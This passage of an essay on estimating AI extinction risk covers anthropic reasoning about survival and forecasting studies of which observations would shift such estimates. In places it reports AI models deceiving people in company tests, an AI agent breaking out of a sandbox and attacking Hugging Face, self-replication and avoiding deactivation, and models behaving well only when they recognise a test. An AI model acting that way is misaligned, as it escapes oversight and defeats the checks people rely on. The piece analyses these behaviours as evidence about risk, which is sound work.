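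They illustrate this with an eruption like that of Toba in Indonesia, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people some 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 histories of that length, 500 have no eruption and 50 have one that people survive. Survivors therefore find an eruption in only 50 of their 550 histories, or 1 in 11, when the true chance is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

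In general, if *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the true chance exceeds the share survivors find by a factor of

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*.

This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and his coauthors conclude that for disasters certain to kill everyone, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Ćirković and colleagues use this to attack a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had reasoned that colliders could not trigger the collapse of the vacuum, a hypothetical event that would destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody could have observed such a collapse, so the Earth's long survival is not evidence that these collisions are safe.

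The claimed bias is smaller where other evidence exists. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk of a collision with a black hole from what they know about nearby stars, without relying on the Earth's history. Ćirković and colleagues list AI among the human-made risks to humanity's survival, but they focus on natural risks and note that deep history is seldom a guide to human-made ones.

### Why the record is still reliable

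Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the 5.5 but not the conclusion. The arithmetic shows what survivors should expect to find if they already know that the rate is one half, but real scientists know the record and want to find the rate.

Suppose people look back over eleven periods of a million years each and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. They compare two possible eruption rates, one every two periods and one every eleven. The chance of surviving each eruption is again 10%.

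| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Nothing wiped people out in eleven periods | 281 to 1 for the low rate |
| Given that, there was exactly one eruption | 3.9 to 1 for the high rate |
| Both together | 72 to 1 for the low rate |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Survivors on a planet with frequent eruptions would tend to find few in their past, because many would probably have killed them. But such a planet would hardly ever have survivors. The chance of lasting eleven periods is 0.14% at the high rate and 39% at the low one. Thomas calls it base-rate neglect to consider the middle row without the top one, like interpreting a medical test result without considering how common the disease is.

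The combined ratio of 72 to 1 is the same as for a coin that landed heads once in eleven flips. The chance of surviving an eruption doesn't affect it because, given one eruption, people were equally likely to survive it at either rate. With a long enough record, people can be confident that the true rate is close to the one they observe.

Thomas argues that survivors may use the top row too. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill could have seen that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, while Jack could not have. They both know the same history and who lives on which planet. The only relevant difference in their knowledge is that he can say "I am Jack" and she can say "I am Jill". Neither statement is more probable at one rate of eruptions than at another, so if Jill may count the Earth's survival as evidence, Jack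 may too.

This argument depends on a disputed principle. When people know that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, they normally give heads a probability of 50%. Thomas thinks they should do so even if the result affects how many people will ever live, but expects some philosophers to disagree. The alternative is hard to accept, because ordinary reasoning about a coin would depend on how the result might affect the size of future populations.

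Thomas finds a similar error in a 2019 estimate of humanity's natural extinction rate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is a million times more likely if the yearly risk of extinction is one in 100 million than if it is about one in 14,000. The three researchers worried that such figures could mislead, because a species might need a long time before any of its members could study its past. If humans needed 200,000 years to reach that point, anyone who studied humanity's past would find that it had survived at least that long, whatever the risk. Thomas replies that learning humans had needed that long would itself be evidence that the risk was low, because it would show how much time humanity had gone without becoming extinct.

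### A plan made in advance

Christopher King's *Anthropically Blind* argues that people who accept the anthropic shadow will want to break their own plans. Suppose a player thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair, with sides marked zero and one, or to always land on zero. Before each flip, the player states the probability of a one. A one kills the player and ends the game. A friend receives cookies according to a proper scoring rule even if the player dies, which avoids the problem of markets that cannot pay out.

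A coin that can land on one has a 1-in-128 chance of producing seven zeros in a row. After seven zeros, the probability that the player has such a coin is therefore 1/129, and the probability of a one on the next flip is half that, 1/258, or about 0.4%. A player who thinks survival is uninformative would still put the probability of a one at 25%.

Now suppose the player has to choose this answer before the first flip. It will matter only if the game reaches seven zeros, and the coin is harmless in 128 of every 129 games that do, so 1/258 earns the friend the most cookies on average. A believer in the shadow would also choose 1/258 in advance, but would abandon it after seven zeros, even though it was chosen for that situation. In the worked case, the best probability of danger to choose in advance for use after the deadline is likewise one third.

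A commenter objected with the example of Russian roulette played with a revolver that has one bullet and an unknown number of chambers. Players can use what they learn from the first round only if they survive it, so the commenter thought they might learn nothing. King replied that survival rules out a revolver with a single chamber. The commenter conceded only this, but survival is also evidence that the revolver has more chambers. Players had a 50% chance of surviving the first round with two chambers and an 83% chance with six, so survival favors six chambers over two by 5 to 3.

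King admits that the argument does not strictly cover disasters that could have happened before the reasoner was born. Nobody born after the Cold War could have made a plan before it began. King still thinks people should reason about the Cold War in the normal way, because it would be very odd if the world had started to work differently when they were born.

### Two rules for one's own existence

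Philosophers have proposed general rules for reasoning from the fact that one exists. The self-sampling assumption is that people should reason as if they were "a random sample from the set of all observers" in their reference class, the group of observers they count themselves among (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Anthropic Bias*). The self-indication assumption is that they should reason as if they were drawn at random from all *possible* observers, with more weight on the more probable ones.

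LessWrong's *Self-Indication Assumption* shows the difference between self-indication and self-sampling with a coin toss that creates one observer if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. An observer who knows only this should give heads a probability of one third under self-indication, because tails creates twice as many observers. Under self-sampling, the probability is one half, because the observer's existence doesn't favor tails.

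The two rules often disagree, but *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* finds that they agree about Cold War survival. Suppose a cold war was equally likely to carry a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction. Under both rules, people living afterwards should favor the lower risk by 90 to 1.

The same method works for the two original hypotheses. Assume that one billion people live before the deadline and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. These are the probabilities of the dangerous hypothesis:

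| What a person knows | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Only that they exist | 50% | 43% |
| That they live before the deadline | 60% | 50% |
| That they live after the deadline | 33% | 33% |

Under self-indication, existing at all is evidence against danger, because extinction would halve the number of people who ever live. Under self-sampling, living before the deadline is evidence for danger, because everyone lives before the deadline if humanity dies out, but only half of all people do if it survives. This is a version of the "doomsday argument", in which living early is evidence that there may not be many people to come. For people who live after the deadline, both rules put the probability of danger at one third, as does ordinary conditioning.

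The agreement depends on how many people each surviving future contains. Suppose the safe future has nine billion people after the deadline instead of one billion, while a dangerous future that survives still has one billion. For someone among the first billion after the deadline, self-indication still gives a one-third probability of danger, but self-sampling gives 71%, which is higher than the 50% estimate of people who think survival is uninformative. Self-sampling gives 88% before the deadline, so survival still lowers the probability of danger, which stays high because of the doomsday argument.

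Neither rule supports the claim that survival is uninformative. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* argues that anyone who still believes the claim should state another rule precisely enough to be tested on other cases. This is fair, because a rule invented only to give an answer of one half here could give absurd answers elsewhere, as it does for the prisoner.

### Those who held a forecast and those born later

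The selection objection is most plausible for a disaster that would have prevented the observer from ever existing. If a supervolcano had wiped out humanity's ancestors a million years ago, the people alive today would never have been born, so they had no earlier beliefs for their survival to test. To count that survival as evidence, they need Thomas's argument about Jack and Jill or a general rule such as self-indication.

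A person who reads a forecast in 2026 and is alive after its deadline has a much stronger case for counting their survival as evidence. They existed before the test and could assign a probability to each outcome, including their own death, so they can make a plan as King's player does. They are also like Leslie's prisoner, and Sober's objection doesn't apply to them because it concerns constants that had their values before anyone lived. Even if the anthropic shadow distorted estimates based on the geological record, they could still learn from their survival and use the survival formula, because they are testing a forecast made beforehand.

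Suppose a grandmother lived through the deadline, and her grandchild was born after it and never held the forecast. Both know what the forecast was and that humanity survived. If survival were evidence only for those who had lived through the deadline, the grandmother should give danger a probability of one third and the grandchild one half, and neither could change the other's mind by sharing what they know. Thomas's argument avoids this odd result because they have the same evidence about the danger, just as Jack and Jill do.

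The same reasoning applies to old prophecies of human extinction. Their failures still count as evidence, even though nobody could have recorded a success.

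## Observations other than survival that bear on long-run risk

An estimate of extinction risk can change in response to accidents, safety tests, new laws and the pace of AI progress between now and 2100, as well as to survival. Some of these observations can change it by more than another year of survival would. Forecasters have tried to work out in advance which ones deserve the most attention.

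### What an indicator is worth

An indicator is an event that people can check long before they learn the outcome they care about. Its value depends on how likely it is and how far each result would move the estimate. Let *p* be someone's current probability of extinction by 2100 and *c* the chance that the indicator event happens. The estimate would become *p*₁ if it happened and *p*₀ if it didn't. The value is then

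*c* × D(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*) × D(*p*₀), where D(*q*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

D is zero when the estimate does not change and grows as the estimate moves away from its starting value. The best possible indicator would be an oracle that revealed whether extinction will happen, and its value would be −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). Dividing an indicator's value by the oracle's gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the indicator removes on average.

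Here are two indicators for someone whose current estimate is 20%:

| Indicator | Chance that it happens | Estimate if it does | Estimate if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 40% | 29% | 14% | 3.3% |
| Dramatic | 1% | 60% | 19.6% | 0.8% |

The dramatic event would triple the estimate, but it probably won't happen, and its absence tells the person very little.

Survival to a near date is weak evidence about long-run risk. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction a 0.02% chance by 2030 and a 3% chance by 2100. For an expert with those forecasts, learning at the end of 2030 whether humanity is extinct would remove, on average, about 0.5% of the uncertainty about extinction by 2100. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the outcome in which humanity is extinct, and survivors could use only about a thousandth of it.

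### Skeptics and worriers look for a decisive question

The Forecasting Research Institute developed this approach in two studies published in 2024. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, it brought together eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

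Skeptics and concerned participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Permanent disempowerment did not count. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited new attention to AI risk from governments and the public. Each side could summarize the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

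The participants and organizers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers would change people's estimates. The one that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. For a typical pair, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, the answer would on average shrink the gap by about 1.2 percentage points, or 5%.

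For this pair, a "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic would barely change. A "no" would narrow it to about 19. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from concerned people becoming less worried if several more years pass without such a finding.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates by 2030. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would give extinction at least a 5% chance. These questions are of little use to anyone else because they don't specify what evidence would have persuaded the researchers or superforecasters.

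Some popular topics were worthless as indicators. The median participant in either group would learn nothing about long-run risk from whether the US economy grows by 4% a year until 2030, or whether the US government requires developers to test AI systems before deployment.

The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. The concerned participants gave a median probability of 40%, and the skeptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by a median year of 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. If much of their disagreement is about when the danger would arise, it is unsurprising that no single question due by 2030 would do much to settle it.

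### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each to find better questions. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then named events before then, usually at three successive dates, that would change this probability substantially. The interviewers asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening, to discourage dramatic but useless answers.

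The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skeptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the team used these quick ratings, along with colleagues' guesses at what worried experts would say, to choose a shortlist. The superforecasters and 11 concerned experts then forecast the shortlisted questions more carefully, though each expert saw only some of them. These are the average shares of uncertainty that the leading questions would remove:

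| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and the world's response achieves little | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning keeps doubling every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
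| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and fairly cheap to make | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| A leading company's AI system behaves deceptively | 2030 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| Nobody has built an AGI that passes tests of alignment | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Questions about concrete harm were the most informative to the superforecasters, while the experts found it most informative to know whether anyone had solved alignment. But the rankings are fragile, and none of the differences between questions was statistically significant. The second row scored high among superforecasters largely because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of the extinction risk that person estimated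 came from futures where AI first shuts people out in this way.

Several indicators together could matter much more than one. Seven superforecasters considered every combination of outcomes for four leading questions, two due in 2030 and two in 2050. On average they gave extinction by 2100 a 0.94% chance, which would rise to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. The absence of all four events would be far more reassuring than survival to 2050, which by itself would barely lower the superforecasters' 2022 median.

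McCaslin and colleagues found that their own questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting sites due by the same year. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public.

### Which of these questions have resolved

Most of the questions stay open until 2030 or later, but events have already satisfied at least two. One question in the adversarial collaboration asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, so the proof announced in November 2026 meets the condition.

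The concerned group had given such a solution a 10% chance and the skeptics 20%, so the people more worried about AI were also more surprised. Neither group had expected it to change their estimates of catastrophe much. The skeptics' median estimate would have been 0.12% with a solution and 0.10% without one, and the concerned group's would have been 20% with one and about 24% without.

The conditional trees question about deception is easy to satisfy, because a leading company only has to report publicly that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests in which their own models deceived people, so on a plain reading the answer is yes. The experts had given a yes an average probability of 66% and the superforecasters 32%, so this outcome favors the experts by about 2 to 1.

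In 2023 the superforecasters expected that a "yes" would, on average, about triple their estimates. Their average was 0.25%, so it would still be below 1%. They could also reasonably decline to triple their estimates now. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a skeptic and a worried person may picture different events when they read the same question. A skeptic who had imagined an AI system sabotaging a company might see little significance in a model that lied during a test designed to elicit lies.

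### Near misses

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is evidence that the yearly risk is fairly low. The close calls seem to be evidence of a higher risk. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine under pressure from American ships. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

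The yearly risk of war is the number of close calls per year times the chance that a close call ends in war. Suppose historians know of five close calls in 80 years, none of which led to war. Laplace's rule then estimates the chance of war per close call as 1/7, which makes the yearly risk 5/80 × 1/7, or 0.9%. If historians then find five more close calls in an archive, the estimated rate of close calls doubles, but the estimated chance that each one ends in war falls to 1/12, so the yearly risk rises only to 1.0%.

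The two effects nearly cancel because the historians began with so little idea of how dangerous a close call is. If they had started with good reason to think that about one in a hundred close calls ends in war, learning of five more close calls without war would barely change that figure, and the estimated yearly risk would nearly double. So it matters whether Petrov's decision was luck or the kind of judgment most officers would have shown. If it was luck, discovering another such case should raise the estimated risk.

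The comparison is harder for AI, because the nuclear weapons of 1983 could already have killed hundreds of millions of people. An AI agent that escapes its restrictions but is too weak to do much harm has not come close to killing everyone. Its escape may be evidence about what a stronger system would try to do, but catching it shows little about whether people could catch a stronger one.

### Smaller disasters

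People worried about AI disagree about how likely existential catastrophe would be after an AI disaster. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a disaster with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, followed within three years by one ten times as large. The concerned participants' median probability of existential catastrophe, if this happened, was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The second figure was below their starting estimate. One participant in this group said 90% and another said 6%.

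A possible reason for the lower answers is that disasters provoke a response. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne name four ways humanity could survive. AI may never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, people may ban systems that powerful, the systems may have goals that make them spare humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. They suggest using accidents to win support for a ban, but they expect a ban to be hard to achieve because countries and companies are racing one another and would each gain from continuing. An accident could therefore be evidence that AI is more dangerous than people thought, and also reduce the danger by prompting a response.

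A Manifold user has proposed estimating the chance of the largest AI disasters from the frequency of smaller ones. Deaths in wars and epidemics roughly follow a power law, in which the share of disasters that reach a given size falls by a constant factor each time that size doubles. If deaths in AI disasters do the same, people could count the small disasters, fit a curve and use it to estimate the chance of one that kills everybody.

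Estimating the risk of extinction from smaller AI disasters depends heavily on how quickly disasters become rarer as their death tolls rise. Suppose people count AI disasters that kill at least 1,000. Killing all eight billion people would take eight million times as many deaths. If the share of disasters that reach a given death toll falls with the square root of the toll, about one in 2,800 would kill everyone, but if it falls in direct proportion to the toll, only one in eight million would. There have been far too few deadly AI disasters to tell which rate is right, so forecasters would have to estimate it from wars or plagues.

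Classifying the deaths is also difficult. If a laboratory uses AI to design a virus that then escapes and kills ten million people, counting those deaths as an AI disaster would change the curve a great deal. The proposal's author had not settled whether to count them.

A more basic objection is that extinction by a superintelligent system may not belong on the curve. The number of bar fights in a country is a poor guide to the chance of a coup, though both are violent, because a coup requires organization and its planners have reason to avoid small fights that would expose them. A system able to plan humanity's destruction might likewise cause no smaller disasters first. The proposal's author replies that the argument for such a sudden jump from a few deaths to eight billion rests on thought experiments too weak to justify abandoning the usual pattern.

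Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones is most reasonable for accidents and misuse, where a large disaster could be a bigger version of a small one. For a deliberate takeover, the lack of mid-sized disasters is reassuring only if one thinks weaker systems would have attempted one and partly succeeded.

### What 2025 and 2026 add

People who fear danger from AI soon, people who fear it later in the century, and skeptics interpret the observations of the past two years differently. Each should ask how likely these observations were beforehand, assuming their own view was right.

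AI progress has been faster than most forecasters expected, as the tournament's resolved questions showed. People worried about early danger would have predicted this, while those worried about late danger could have expected either fast or slow progress. So could skeptics whose doubts are about what AI would do rather than when it will arrive. The median skeptic in the adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

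In Cappelen and colleagues' scheme, fast progress makes the first of the four routes to survival less likely to work but doesn't affect the others. Suppose each route has a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones fail. The chance that all four fail is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If fast progress cuts the first route's chance to 10%, the chance that all four fail rises to 0.9 × 0.5³, or about 11%. Fast progress also moves more of the risk into the next few years.

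The second development is that AI agents have acted outside their limits. In the best-known case, AI from OpenAI broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People worried about early danger and people worried about late danger would both have expected such incidents, though the second group would have expected little harm while the systems were still weak. Skeptics who expect all complex software to misbehave would not be surprised either, but those who think of AI as a tool with no tendency to resist its users need to explain why the incidents happened.

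The incidents gave people a warning while the damage was limited, which should also be some comfort to anyone who had expected dangerous behavior to appear suddenly in a system already too strong to stop. Whether the warning lowers the risk depends on how companies and governments respond.

Developers have also reported that some newer models overstep their limits less often in safety tests. A skeptic would have expected this, since engineers usually fix faults once they find them. Someone who expects the danger to come later, from much stronger systems, would have expected it too, but would doubt that the fixes will hold in those systems. The results are harder to reconcile with the view that current methods are already failing. However, a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during that test, so if models can often recognize tests, good results are weaker evidence than they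 seem.

To see how the three observations combine, take the person who divided their belief among early danger, late danger and near safety, with a 28.4% chance of extinction by 2100. The probabilities below are invented to show the method:

| Observation | Early danger | Late danger | Near safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Agents act outside their limits | 80% | 70% | 40% |
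| Safety tests improve | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| All three, if independent | 25.6% | 16.8% | 12.8% |
| Weight before | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Weight after | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

If the risk on each view stays the same, the new weights raise the total to about 34%. But if a skeptic would have given the incidents a 70% chance instead of 40%, the total ends at 28%, almost exactly where it began. Most of the argument about the past two years therefore depends on how surprised a skeptic should be that AI agents break rules. Few skeptics wrote down a probability beforehand, and people can easily misremember having expected whatever happened.

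### An outsider makes up his mind

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, began to study extinction risk from AI seriously in 2026. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he had worried more about climate change and had partly avoided the subject of AI risk, fearing that it would give him moral duties he didn't want. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety, and later asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of his new institute. Gowers accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

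Tsimerman's decision resembles the questions that scored highest in the adversarial collaboration, since it is a case of a trusted colleague changing his mind. But it is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. That could have led him to change careers even if he had thought the risk was small.

In January 2025 Gowers recorded a long conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Gowers mainly argued that AI would need wants of its own in order to want to kill people, and he questioned whether it had any. The Hugging Face incident bears on this argument, and Gowers found some of its details disturbing. But an agent can break rules simply because doing so helps it finish an assigned task. Suppose an outsider gives a 10% probability to the view that AI systems will develop dangerous goals. If such an incident was 60% likely on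 that view and 30% likely otherwise, the probability should rise to 18%.

Gowers also read Yudkowsky and Soares's book and thought it better than he had expected. He describes the debate as layers of arguments, replies and replies to the replies, and admits that until recently he knew only the first layer. Reading a book doesn't change anything about AI, but it can justify a new estimate for a reader who had never heard the replies to his objections. Someone who already knew those replies in 2025 has no reason to change their estimate after reading them again.

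Gowers also calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is a good reason to study the danger, but not evidence about how likely it is. He says he is "far too uncertain" to try to persuade readers of any particular position.
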